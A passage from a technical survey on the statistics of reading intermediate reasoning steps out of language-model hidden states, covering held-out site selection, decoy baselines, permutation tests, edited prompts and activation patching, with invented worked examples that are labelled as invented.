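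For religion and party, the same head won 87 of the 200 splits. For race and religion, no head won more than 22. In that case, the 0.21 shows that the search tends to find something, but it gives little reason to believe in any particular head. (Zahedi and colleagues ran a split-half check on their edits to hidden states, and it changed the success rates by at most five points.)

### Why splitting doesn't fix the any-site rule

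Under the any-site rule, every item gets its own site, so there is no single site to choose on one half and test on the other. If the researcher in the invented example ran the any-site search on each half separately, they would find about 78% of the true countries and about 40% of the decoys both times. This apparent replication would not show that the hits are real, because accidental hits would also occur at a similar rate in both halves.

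Choosing a site separately for each item would require a second measurement of the same item. The researcher could ask each question in two wordings, find the site where the country ranks highest in one, and check only that site in the other. This would remove accidental matches that depend on the wording but not those that depend on the topic, because a lens that shows "France" for any question about wine will do so in both wordings. The researcher would therefore still have to put decoys through the same procedure.

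### When the location of a step varies

Using one site for every item may miss real steps, so Hong and colleagues accept a hit at any layer. If a step's location varies between items, the held-out rate is correct for the chosen site but underestimates how often the model carries out the step.

However, differences between models only justify choosing a site for each model, and much of the remaining variation may be between reasoning steps. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies small transformers trained to compute six hidden states, or latent steps, before answering, like Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models. Each problem is a chain of calculations with remainders, such as multiplying the current value by the next input, adding 1 and taking the remainder after division by 50. In problems with two intermediate values, the first became readable early in the latent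 steps and the second near the end. In some training runs, only the second became readable. A single site for both values would fail here, but a researcher can use the selection items to choose a site for each step in each model.

A single layer can also work for items that differ in where the value first becomes readable. A value that first becomes readable at layer 7 in one question and at layer 15 in another may be readable at layer 20 in both. Ni and Zou, for example, could read the bridge entity in eight consecutive layers of their model.

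If a single site misses too much, the researcher can choose a small set of sites. They start with the site that has hits on the most selection questions, then add the site that has hits on the most remaining questions, and continue until they have perhaps five. On the test questions, they accept a hit at any of the five. The table compares this rule with the others and adds invented results for the five sites. The last column gives the possible share of real detections, ignoring sampling error, without assuming that accidental hits are independent of real ones.

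| Rule (invented example) | True countries | Decoys | Corrected rate | Range without independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One held-out site | 46% | 1% | 45% | 45–46% |
| Any of five held-out sites | 60% | 4% | 58% | 56–60% |
| Any of all 320 sites | 78% | 40% | 63% | 38–78% |

The five sites recover most of what the full search finds, and the result depends little on how the accidental hits are distributed. They could miss steps that the model carries out at unusual sites, but here the corrected rates of 58% and 63% are within sampling error of each other.

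A site rule based on token roles lets the position vary between questions without adding any tries. For example, "the last token of the starting entity's name, at layer 18" gives a different position in each question but only one site per item. The site may depend on anything about the item except the readout's result, so a researcher could use one layer for questions about countries and another for questions about people. A token-role rule fails if the model stores the value at a token whose role the researcher didn't anticipate, and it doesn't help if the layer varies unpredictably.

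A third option is to average over layers fixed in advance instead of taking the maximum. Liang and Pan apply the logit lens at each latent step and average the probability of the intermediate value over all layers and all test problems. In problems with a single intermediate value, this average ranges from 0.359 to 0.709 across the six steps, whereas a uniform distribution over the 50 possible values would give 0.02. They report the whole range instead of only the best step, so they select neither a layer nor a position.

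Averaging works well here because their model has only three layers. In a 32-layer model where the value is readable in eight layers, the average hit rate would be about 25% even if every item encoded the value, so the researcher should fix a narrower range of layers beforehand. Robbani also reports averages over all the heads in each quarter of the model. For age and party, the highest of these is 0.47, compared with about 0.6 for a single head chosen on held-out data. An average also doesn't give the share of items that encode the value, since 50% could mean that half of the items encode it in every layer or that all items encode it in half of the layers.

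The layers or sites in such a rule must be fixed in advance. Robbani tested one head on all six pairs of attributes without choosing it again for each pair, and found correlations of 0.33 to 0.67. But Robbani acknowledges first noticing this head because it kept appearing among the ten best for individual pairs. Similarly, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports a probe accuracy of 83% at a fixed setting that was chosen after seeing the results for all settings. Shuffled labels gave only 12%, so selection can't explain most of that result, but a weaker result would need to be confirmed on new items.

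## Permutation tests that repeat the whole search

Held-out selection uses up half the items to choose the site, and it can't correct an any-site rate. A permutation test uses all the items and works for either rule. The researcher gives each question another question's target and reruns the whole search, repeating both steps hundreds of times to see how high the search scores when the targets are wrong. For the any-site rule, the average of these scores is close to the decoy rate. The test also gives the spread of these scores, which shows whether chance alone could have produced the reported score.

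### The procedure

Let $T$ be the number that the study reports, such as the hit rate at the best site, the any-site rate or the accuracy of the best probe. The test has four steps:

1. Run the search with the true targets and record the result, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the targets across items of the same kind, so that each question gets the bridge country of a randomly drawn question.
3. Repeat every step that used the targets, including the choice of site, and record the new result, $T^{(b)}$.
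4. Do steps 2 and 3 $B$ times and compute

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{1 + B}.$$

In the invented example, the best of the 320 sites scores 49% on all 200 questions. The 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima is 6%, and none of the 999 shuffles reaches 49%, so $p$ is 1/1,000, the smallest value that 999 shuffles can give.

The 6% is higher than the 2.4% average calculated earlier for 320 sites with equal chance hit rates, because it is a 95th percentile and because some sites show country names more readily than others. A shuffle also sometimes assigns a question its own country. With 50 equally common countries, this happens in about 2% of questions, which adds about one percentage point at a site where the hit rate for the true country is 50%. The researcher should keep these cases, because the argument for the p-value assumes that every arrangement can occur.

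When the statistic is the any-site rate, the shuffled scores centre on 40% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The observed 78% is about 11 standard deviations higher, so $p$ is again 0.001.

Step 3 also covers choices other than the site. A researcher who tried top-1, top-5 and top-10 criteria and reported the best has to try all three in every shuffle. The hidden states and the J-lens don't depend on the targets, so the researcher computes the states and fits the lens only once. A program can't repeat choices that someone made after looking at the results, such as Robbani's choice of one attention head to test on every pair of attributes.

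### Why shuffling gives a fair comparison

The null hypothesis is that the hidden states carry no information about which target belongs to which item. If that is true, the real assignment of countries to questions is one of many equally likely assignments. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Gröger and colleagues define it for paired data to mean that reordering one side of the pairs leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The observed score is then equally likely to have any rank among the $B+1$ scores, so $p$ is valid for the same reason as the p-value for a single item. The 1 in the numerator stands for the real assignment. Without it, $p$ could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

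Exchangeability fails if targets match their questions for a reason the researcher doesn't want to count. Suppose half of the questions ask about landmarks, mostly in Europe, and half about athletes, mostly from South America. A lens that shows European countries whenever a question mentions a landmark would do better with the true targets than with shuffled ones, even if it never singled out the right country. The researcher can prevent this by shuffling targets only among questions that share a template. The test then measures whether the lens provides information about the country beyond what the template provides. This restriction reduces power somewhat, because a small group has few possible arrangements and shuffling often gives a question its true target back.

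Questions that share a starting entity need a different restriction. If five questions ask about the Eiffel Tower in different words, all five have the target France, and their hits tend to occur together. Giving them five different countries would break up this cluster, so the shuffled scores would vary less than real scores do by chance, and $p$ would be too small. The researcher should instead shuffle the countries among the entities, so that all five Eiffel Tower questions get the same new country. This requires a reasonable number of entities, because five entities with different countries have only 120 arrangements, and $p$ could not fall below about 0.008.

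### Correlated sites and the Bonferroni correction

Each shuffle applies to all sites at once, so if layers 17 to 21 tend to show the same wrong country, they also do so in the shuffled searches, and the shuffled maxima reflect this correlation. The researcher therefore doesn't need to estimate an effective number of sites. This works only if all layers get the same shuffle, as Gröger and colleagues require, because separate shuffles would make chance matches at neighbouring layers look independent.

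The Bonferroni correction is the simplest alternative. It multiplies the smallest p-value from any site by the number of sites. The result is valid however the sites depend on each other, but the correction is for 320 attempts even if the sites behave like 100 independent ones, so it misses more real effects. It also requires many more shuffles. For one site to be significant at the 5% level, its p-value must be at most 0.05/320, or about 0.00016, which takes at least 6,399 shuffles. A test based on the maximum across sites can reach a p-value of 0.05 with 19 shuffles, although a researcher would want several hundred for a stable result.

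Correcting each site separately and then reporting the best corrected score can still inflate the result. When Gröger and colleagues did this on simulated networks with no real similarity, the best score still rose with the number of layers. It stayed stable when they applied the correction to the maximum itself.

They trace the method to Westfall and Young (1993), whose version goes by the name maxT, and to Nichols and Holmes (2002), who described it for brain imaging. The problem there is much the same as in a transformer, because researchers test thousands of neighbouring locations whose signals are correlated. (It is also the problem that the dead salmon made famous.)

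### Shuffling by lookup

For a lens, the test needs almost no computation beyond the original search. Let $R_{i,m}(v)$ be the rank of country $v$ at site $m$ in question $i$. The researcher stores this rank once for every question, site and candidate country, which in the invented example makes 200 × 320 × 50, or 3.2 million numbers. If $\pi_b$ is the $b$-th shuffle, the shuffled maximum is

$$T^{(b)} = \max_{m}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[R_{i,m}(v_{\pi_b(i)}) \le 5\big].$$

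Each shuffle takes 64,000 lookups, and a laptop can do 999 shuffles in seconds. The any-site rate takes even less computation. It depends only on the best rank over all sites, so a table of 200 questions by 50 countries is enough.

The same idea works for Patchscopes. The generated texts don't depend on the target, so a researcher can search the saved texts for other names without rerunning the model.

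Probes are harder, because they learn from the targets and the researcher has to retrain them after every shuffle. With 320 sites, five folds and 999 shuffles, that makes about 1.6 million fits. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, avoids this with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large weights. Its predictions for held-out items are a fixed matrix times the labels,

$$\hat{u} = S\,\tilde{y},$$

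where $S$ depends on the hidden states, the folds and the size of the penalty but not on the labels $\tilde{y}$. The researcher computes $S$ once per site, and multiplying it by the shuffled labels gives exactly what a retrained probe would predict. In a test with 1,000 items in each of two classes and vectors of 2,048 numbers, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and each shuffle about a millisecond. Braun estimates that 2,000 shuffles would take 1.9 hours with refitting, against 2.4 seconds with the shortcut. For 50 countries, the researcher can replace the vector of labels with a table of 50 columns, one per country.

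Braun chooses the penalty on an inner split of the training data. If that choice uses the true labels, probes trained on shuffled labels get a penalty tuned for the real task, which could put them at a disadvantage. Fixing the penalty in advance or choosing it again for each shuffle is safer.

### Three applications to other targets

The following studies use permutation tests on hidden states, but none looks for a reasoning step. They are still useful because they involve the same search over layers or the same problem of correcting for it.

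*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tests whether a language model's hidden states separate true statements from false ones. Each true statement is paired with a false one that differs in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". At each of 29 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method takes the difference between the two hidden states of each pair, finds the main direction of these differences, and uses it to classify statements from held-out pairs. On a control set of 45 pairs about well-known facts, the best layer has an AUC of 0.938.

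To build the null distribution, Vicidomini randomly swaps the "true" and "false" labels within each pair, reruns the scan over all layers, and records the best AUC. Over 200 such shuffles, the mean is 0.588 and the 95th percentile is 0.664. None reaches the observed 0.938, so $p$ is 1/201, or about 0.005. The usual chance level of 0.5 would have been too low a baseline by almost 0.09. Swapping within pairs is a good example of a restricted shuffle because it leaves each pair's topic and wording unchanged.

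Braun wants to know whether a model saw the questions of a benchmark during training. A probe tries to tell the suspect questions from reference questions that were presumably not in the training data. Braun tests how the probe's accuracy changes with depth, using a weighted sum over layers whose weights add up to zero, and subtracts a baseline, which is the same quantity for a comparison between two groups of reference questions. A more obvious statistic is the probe's highest accuracy at any layer, minus the accuracy of a classifier that sees only surface features such as length and spelling. Braun doesn't use it because in simulations without contamination it gave false positives in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on how many surface features the classifier used.

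One result appeared significant ($p$ = 0.0075), but the shuffles held the baseline fixed even though it came from a random split of the reference questions. When Braun repeated the split with different random seeds, the baseline varied 1.3 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores. Including this variation raised $p$ to 0.0745. The same mistake is possible in a search for intermediate values if a researcher subtracts an estimated baseline from the observed score. The null distribution then has to include the error of that estimate.

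Gröger and colleagues applied the test to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of models, each with one vision model and one language model, on 1,024 images with matching texts. For each pair, they took the highest similarity over all combinations of layers. They then shuffled which text belonged to which image and repeated the search over layers.

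They report a calibrated score as well as a p-value. If $\tau$ is the 95th percentile of the shuffled maxima and 1 is the highest possible similarity, the score is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The correlation between similarity and the language model's performance fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall geometry and from 0.89 to 0.39 for another. It stayed at about 0.85 for measures based only on whether items have the same close neighbours in both models. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the distances between them. The search over layers explains only part of the drop, because the shuffles also remove a second bias, which gives models with longer vectors higher scores on the geometric measures even if their representations are unrelated.

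The calibrated score has the same form as the correction for decoys, but uses the 95th percentile instead of the average. In the invented example, the score is 46% for the best site. For the any-site rule, $\tau$ is about 46% and the score is 59%, compared with a corrected rate of 63%. The calibrated score is a cautious measure of how far a result exceeds chance. Subtracting the average is better suited to estimating the share of real detections.

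### The first layer at which a step appears

Researchers often report the first layer at which they can read a value. If a model works through a multi-step question one hop at a time, the bridge entity should become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports evidence against this order, using questions of up to four hops. It applies Patchscopes to two models and records the earliest layer from which the method generates text mentioning each entity. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer to four-hop questions appears at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity appears at the subject's last token at layer 5.6.

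Accidental hits bias the earliest layer downwards, because it is a minimum over many layers and only hits before the real one can change it. Suppose two entities both become readable at layer 20 in every question. At each earlier layer, the readout produces one of them by accident in 0.5% of questions and the other in 5%. If accidents at different layers are independent, the average first layer is 19.1 for the first entity and 12.8 for the second. The second would seem to appear six layers earlier just because its name is more common. As with the any-site rule, adding questions doesn't reduce the bias, because each question has its own search.

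*Layer-Order Inversion* warns that texts generated from early layers can be nearly random and may mention a common country or city that happens to be the right one. To reduce this noise, it also reports results for the 10% of texts most similar to the question, selected either across the whole dataset or separately for each question.

| Llama 3 8B, four-hop questions | First bridge entity, subject token | Final answer, last token |
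|---|---|---|
| All texts | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Most similar 10% of the dataset | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| Most similar 10% per question | 5.9 | 5.1 |

The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8. The filter also can't remove every accident, since a text about the wrong person from the right country may be quite similar to the question. This comparison shows no inversion in GPT-J, the other model, where the first bridge entity appears at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

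For Llama 3 8B, the paper also reports that the answer came strictly first in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions where Patchscopes found both entities. The increase fits the paper's explanation that models recall facts several hops ahead from the context as a whole, but it would also occur if longer questions more often ended in common names. The paper concludes that two-hop questions show no inversion overall, so the 37% suggests that the order in a single question is noisy.

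A permutation test could help separate these explanations, but *Layer-Order Inversion* doesn't report one. The researcher would shuffle the final answers among the four-hop questions, look for the shuffled answers in the saved texts, and count how often they appear before the true bridge entity. Shuffled answers will turn up for fewer questions, so the count should be divided by the number of all questions, not just those where both entities appear. If shuffled answers came first almost as often as true ones, the inversion would mostly be an artifact of the search. A large difference would show that the early answers are specific to their questions.

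Other studies look for the first layer on a curve of accuracy averaged across questions, instead of in each question. Averaging removes much of the noise, but the curve can still cross a threshold by chance. A common safeguard is a persistence rule, which requires several consecutive layers above the threshold. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *One Mistake, Three Layers* that this rule can fail badly if neighbouring layers are correlated. They simulated data with 65 layers and a weak signal that started at layer 20. A rule of three consecutive layers placed the start at layer 22 when the layers were independent, but at layer 1 when neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.9. A rule of five layers gave the right answer.

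That comparison rests on a single simulated curve for each setting, so their measurement on a real network is more informative. The network, Boltz-1, predicts the structure of proteins together with the molecules that bind to them, and the probes predict which parts of a protein line a binding pocket. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times and applied each shuffle to all 48 layers. They set each layer's threshold so that about 5% of shuffled scores would exceed it. The table compares the measured share of shuffled curves that had a false start with the share expected if the 48 layers were independent.

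| Consecutive layers required | Independent layers (calculated) | Boltz-1 (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | about 70% |
| 3 | under 1% | 12–17% |
| 5 | under 0.01% | 4–7% |

Correlation between layers makes false hits cluster, so a false hit in at least one layer becomes less likely, but a run of them becomes much more likely. A researcher who shuffled the labels separately at each layer would get results close to the middle column and believe that a run of three layers was more than enough. A run of five works for this network and these probes, but a different model may need more or fewer.

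A researcher can also take the threshold from the shuffled maxima, which avoids having to choose a number of layers. In the invented example, this threshold is 6%. The chance that any site without information exceeds it is about 5%, so the first layer above it is unlikely to be a false positive. However, a weak signal may not cross the threshold until several layers after it begins.

This delay is a problem for comparisons between hops. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues point out that a weaker signal crosses a fixed threshold later than a stronger one, even if both start at the same layer. If the answer is easier to read than the bridge entity, it can seem to come first even when the model computes both at the same time. They suggest simulating two signals that start together but differ in strength, and trusting a difference in timing only if it exceeds the delay in the simulation. In their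 data, the first layer above the threshold was uninformative because the probes were above it at all 48 layers.

### What a small p-value leaves open

A p-value doesn't measure the size of an effect. Vicidomini reports the same $p$ of 0.005 for three datasets with AUCs of 0.938, 0.792 and 0.638, because 0.005 is the smallest value that 200 shuffles can give. Large test sets also make tiny effects significant. With 10,000 questions, the shuffled any-site rates in the invented example would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A rate of 42% would be four standard deviations above the null mean of 40%, although the corrected rate would be only 3%.

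The shuffled maxima also don't show how much the 49% overstates the true rate at the chosen site, because they come from a search in which no site has any information. When several sites really encode the country, picking the highest score favors sites where chance raised it, and the resulting overstatement depends on how similar the good sites are. The held-out score of 46% is a better estimate of the true rate.

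Cues in the prompt can also produce a small p-value. Shuffling breaks the link between the target and everything else in the question, so a lens that shows "France" only because the prompt mentions Paris will easily score higher than the shuffled searches. Vicidomini found such a cue in the statements about facts. If a statement ends with the word that makes it true or false, the hidden state at that position contains the word itself. With this cue present, the average AUC across six models was 0.534 at the embedding layer, before the models had computed anything. Adding a full stop and reading the hidden state there made the last token identical in both statements and returned the AUC to 0.5. The shuffles could not have revealed the problem, because swapping the labels destroys the cue along with the signal.

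Finally, the p-value would be just as small if the model encoded the country but never used it, because the shuffles change only the researcher's list of targets, not the prompts or the model's computation.

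## Changing the problem or the hidden state

A researcher can edit the question instead of the list of targets, so that the correct value of a step changes from $v$ to $v'$, then read the same site again and check whether the readout also changes from $v$ to $v'$. This tests whether the hidden state depends on the problem in the right way. Testing whether the answer depends on the hidden state requires editing the hidden state itself.

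### Editing the question

In the invented example, the bridge country is in the lens's top five at the held-out site for 46 of the 100 test questions. The researcher replaces the starting entity in each of these 46 questions with one from another country, such as the Sagrada Familia with the Eiffel Tower, and reads the lens again at the same site. A hit counts as following the change if the new country enters the top five and the old one leaves it. This happens for 40 of the 46 hits.

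If the site stays fixed, chance can explain almost none of these 40, because a wrong country appears there in only 1% of questions. But a researcher who searched all 320 sites for the new country would find it by chance in about 40% of the edited questions, which is the null rate of the any-site rule.

The six hits that don't follow are harder to interpret. The model may not have learned which country the new landmark is in, so the researcher should check whether it answers the edited question correctly. It may also compute the new country at a different site, or the original hit may have come from another part of the question.

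Decoys can miss that last case. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where the flamenco guitarist Paco de Lucía was born, and the lens shows "Spain" because of the word "flamenco". The decoys Norway and Peru don't appear, so the null rate is low and the hit looks real. If the researcher replaces Paco de Lucía with Manitas de Plata, a flamenco guitarist born in France, and the lens still shows "Spain", the hit came from the genre.

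A readout that changes when the name is replaced may still depend only on the name. The lens might show "France" for the Eiffel Tower in any sentence, even one that doesn't ask about a country. To test this, the researcher can keep the name and change the relation, for example from the country where Einstein was born to the country where he died. If the readout changes from Germany to the United States, a fixed association with Einstein's name isn't enough to explain it.

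In arithmetic, the researcher can also make edits that should leave a step unchanged. The table shows the correct values for three edits to (4 + 17) × 2 + 7.

| Edit | First step | Second step | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 42 | 49 |
| 17 becomes 18 | 22 | 44 | 51 |
| 2 becomes 3 | 21 | 63 | 70 |
| 7 becomes 9 | 21 | 42 | 51 |

A readout of the first step should change only in the second row. The second and last rows have the same answer but different intermediate values, so comparing them shows whether a readout reflects a step or only the final answer.

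### An early use in two-hop questions

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) apply this idea to 45,595 two-hop prompts and three sizes of LLaMA 2. One prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. Their entity recall score is the log probability of the first token of his name, computed with the logit lens at the last token of the song's title. They then change the description so that it no longer refers to him, by naming another song ("Thriller") or changing the relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If the model works out the bridge entity, the score should be higher for the original description.

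If an edit had no effect on recall, the original score would still be higher for about half of the prompts, so the baseline is 50%. The table shows the share of prompts for which the original score was higher at each model's best layer.

| Changed part of the description | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song or other starting entity | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| Relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |

With this many prompts, the best-site formula estimates that choosing the best layer inflates the result by only about half a percentage point. The 50% baseline matters much more. If some prompts respond to the edit and the rest are at chance, a result of 71% means that (0.71 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 42%, of prompts respond. Under the same assumption, the 63% for changed relations means that 26% respond.

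The 71% also comes from the last layer of the 7B model, where the logit lens shows the model's actual prediction for the next token. Texts often put a singer's name right after a phrase like "the singer of 'Superstition'", so the model may simply be predicting that continuation. The result for changed relations is better evidence of a reasoning step, because it peaks at layer 20 and the song's title stays the same.

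To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues nudged the hidden state in the direction that raises the recall score fastest, then checked whether the model's predictions became more similar to its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 64% of prompts for the 7B model and 61% for the 70B model, so the rate didn't rise with model size as it did for the first hop. They confirmed the 50% baseline with a randomly initialised model.

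For the 7B model, both hops succeeded together in up to 46% of prompts when the edit changed the song and up to 38% when it changed the relation, against a baseline of 25%. If the hops succeeded independently, their separate peak rates would give joint rates of 45% for the song edit (71% × 64%) and 40% for the relation edit (63% × 64%). This comparison is rough because the peaks come from different layers. The joint rates therefore exceed 25% mainly because each hop's own success rate is above 50%, and they provide little evidence that the two hops tend to succeed on the same prompts.

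The averages hide large differences between types of question. When the edit changed the starting entity in the 70B model, both hops succeeded in more than 64% of prompts for 12 of the 52 types. One type, which asks for the national anthem of a country described indirectly, exceeded 64% in all three models with both kinds of edit, so its result is unlikely to come only from searching many types and layers.

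### Testing candidate steps with edited prompts

Yang and colleagues knew which entity to look for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe search for known solutions in models that compute six hidden states before answering. In the same models, they also use edited prompts to find steps without a reference solution.

At each of these hidden states, they take the highest-ranked whole number as the result of a step. They list the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question, results of earlier steps and other highly ranked numbers at the previous position. For each candidate, they write three edited versions of the question, each changing one number the calculation depends on. If the candidate is right, the top number at the same position should change to the new result. If too few edits succeed, they try the next candidate. A solution counts as verified when every step passes.

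They ran this on 460 problems in which all numbers are different and one token long. Their clearest results come from GPT-2 Small trained with Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written reasoning steps with hidden states. They found a verified solution for 93% of its correct answers when at least one of three edits had to succeed, 84% when at least two had to, and 67% when all three had to.

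They allow failures because a model may miscalculate an edited problem or solve it in another way. But accepting one success in three edits gives a false candidate three chances to pass, and each further candidate adds three more. The table compares the measured results with hypothetical false pass rates, which assume that a false candidate passes any single edit 10% of the time, edits are independent, and a step has five false candidates.

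| Edits that must succeed | One false candidate passes (invented) | At least one of five passes (invented) | Correct answers with a verified solution (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27% | 79% | 93% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 13% | 84% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 67% |

Under the loosest rule, the search would accept a false step 79% of the time, even though each edit on its own looks like a reasonably strict test.

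The actual false pass rate is probably well below 10%, because the top number has to change to one particular value. Within the same model, Dilgren and Wiegreffe verified solutions up to 62 percentage points less often for wrong answers than for correct ones. The verified share was also up to 49 points lower in a Llama model than in GPT-2 trained with the same method. If false steps passed easily, these differences should have been smaller.

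The strictest rule can reject solutions whose steps the model really used, because a three-step solution has to pass all nine edits. If the model handled each edit correctly 95% of the time, such a solution would pass only 63% of the time, assuming independence. Requiring two successes out of three for each step would raise this to 98%. That rule therefore looks like the best compromise, which makes 84% the most useful of the three results. A researcher could measure the false pass rate directly by applying the same edits to decoy calculations that give the wrong result, with the same number of candidates per step.

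### Why a detection doesn't show use

If all 46 hits in the invented example had followed the change, the researcher would know that the hidden state encodes the right country, but not whether the model uses it. The model could encode "France" at the held-out site and still get "Paris" from a memorised link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris.

To distinguish these cases, the researcher has to keep the question fixed, change the country in the hidden state, and see whether the answer changes. Editing the question can't distinguish them because it changes both the encoded country and the memorised answer. Better decoys or more test items only make it more certain that the country is readable.

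The most common way to change a hidden state is activation patching, which replaces it with one from another run or another layer. Patching tests whether the answer depends on a hidden state, but the researcher still has to decide where to patch. If they try many patches and count a problem as a success when any one works, they are using the any-site rule again.

### Counting a success if any patch works

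Biran and colleagues report such a result for two-hop questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. They suspected that the model sometimes works out the bridge entity too late, in layers that no longer contain the knowledge needed for the second hop. To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and reran the computation from there. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one such back-patch produced the correct answer.

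A model with 32 layers has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and one with 80 layers has 3,160. If one patch in a thousand gave the correct answer by accident, and patches were independent, at least one patch would succeed on 39% of questions for the smaller model and 96% for the larger. Neighbouring patches are correlated, so the real rate of accidental success would be lower, but a very small chance of success per patch could still account for a large share of the corrected questions.

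In the first version of the paper, Biran and colleagues give rates of 32% to 57% for four LLaMA models. The 80-layer model has the highest rates, but a 40-layer model has lower rates than both 32-layer models, so the number of patches can't be the only factor. The successful patches also cluster in certain layers. At the last token, they mostly move a hidden state from an upper layer to a low one, as the hypothesis predicts. This is some evidence that the successes aren't purely accidental, although patches into low layers also disturb more of the computation and may produce more accidental changes.

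The first version also reports that back-patching kept 100% of the previously correct answers. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because a question counts as kept if even one patch leaves its answer unchanged.

The experiment as described has no comparison with random patches. Researchers could add one by inserting hidden states from unrelated questions at the same pairs of layers and counting how often at least one patch corrects the answer. This comparison is needed because a model that gets a question wrong may rank the right answer second, and almost any disturbance could then move it to first. Alternatively, researchers could choose one pair of layers using half of the questions and test it on the other half. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, since only some patches work and one would have to know which.

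### A control on patches that had already worked

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran a larger search of this kind and did include a random control. They gave two models the 1,319 arithmetic word problems in the GSM8K test set, once with instructions to reason step by step and once with instructions to give only the final number. They took the hidden state of a single token from the written reasoning, inserted it at the same layer at the last token of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue.

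LLaMA 3.1 8B answered 8.7% of the problems correctly without reasoning and 84.6% with it. At least one patch led to the correct answer in 99.5% of problems, including nearly all of those where the written reasoning had failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, at least one patch succeeded in 99.7% of problems. The search covered every token of the reasoning in every second layer, so a solution of 150 tokens gives about 2,400 patches in a 32-layer model.

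For the control, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the inserted hidden states with random vectors of the same length. The random vectors still led to the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. The researchers ran this control for LLaMA on 100 problems, and only on the roughly 65,000 patches that had already worked. They excluded failed patches because random vectors could turn some into successes by chance, which would inflate the result.

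This restriction makes sense for measuring how much a successful patch depends on its content. The dependence seems strong, since four in five successful patches stop working when the content is random. But a null rate for the 99.5% must also count chance successes among the other patches. It would be the share of problems in which at least one random vector works when the researcher tries as many vectors as there were patches in the real search.

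We can't determine this share from the 20.7%. The 100 problems averaged about 650 successful patches each. If the random successes were spread evenly, nearly every problem would have at least one and the null rate would be close to 100%, but if they were concentrated in a few easy problems, the rate could be quite low. Reporting how many problems had at least one random success would have narrowed the range, even without running the control on the failed patches.

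The successful patches may also work without transferring a solution. A hidden state from written reasoning may only cause the model to start reasoning step by step about the problem, which is still in the prompt. LLaMA answered correctly 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, but only 10.8% of the time when a patch led it to give a bare final answer, which is close to the 8.7% without any patch.

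Mehrafarin and colleagues found similar evidence when they looked for the single combination of relative token position and layer that worked for the most problems. If the model could write a long enough continuation, the best combination in the first quarter of the reasoning worked for 71% to 80% of problems, compared with at most 24% in later quarters. Picking the best combination can have added only a few percentage points, because the test covered more than a thousand problems. But the early tokens come before most of the calculation, and 80% is close to the model's usual accuracy when it reasons in writing.

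Random vectors can't test this explanation because they carry neither a solution nor a tendency to reason step by step. Hidden states from the written solution of a different problem would be a better control. If they worked almost as often, the patches would mainly be changing how the model answers.

### Patches with a predicted answer

A patch is much easier to interpret when it should produce one particular wrong answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) used this kind of patch. Their problems list facts about invented names, and the model has to follow a chain of two to six facts, writing down each step. For each step, they changed one fact so that the step led to a different name and the chain to a different final answer. They then took the hidden states from the tokens where the model wrote the new name and inserted them into the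 original run, where it had written the old name.

They counted a patch as a success only if the model gave the final answer that followed from the new name. For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of 851 patches at layer 8 succeeded. When they inserted the same hidden states at a random position outside the written steps, the success rate was 11.3%. Using this as the null rate gives a corrected rate of 74%.

They varied the layer but not the position, which the written step determines, so there was little room for selection. Layer 4 gave a slightly higher rate (78.3%) than layer 8, but they preferred layer 8 because patching an early layer is close to replacing the word itself. The null rate was between 8.9% and 12.5% at the layers they compared.

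Three further controls show what the procedure can and can't produce:

- Patching the changed fact in the prompt, which should redirect the whole chain, gave the predicted answer in 83% of cases. The 76.9% is therefore close to the most one could expect.
- Patching after the model had already answered never changed the answer.
- Inserting a name from an unrelated problem made the model answer with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

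Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also ran the usual test for written reasoning, which edits the text of a step and lets the model continue. Editing the text gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. On matched items, it did so more often than patching, by 11.4 percentage points, and by 20.2 points for two-step chains. This may be because the model rereads the edited text in later layers, which a patch at one layer doesn't fully reproduce. So the text test may overstate how much the answer depends on the hidden states at the written step, but patching may also understate it.

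### A value that is readable at two tokens

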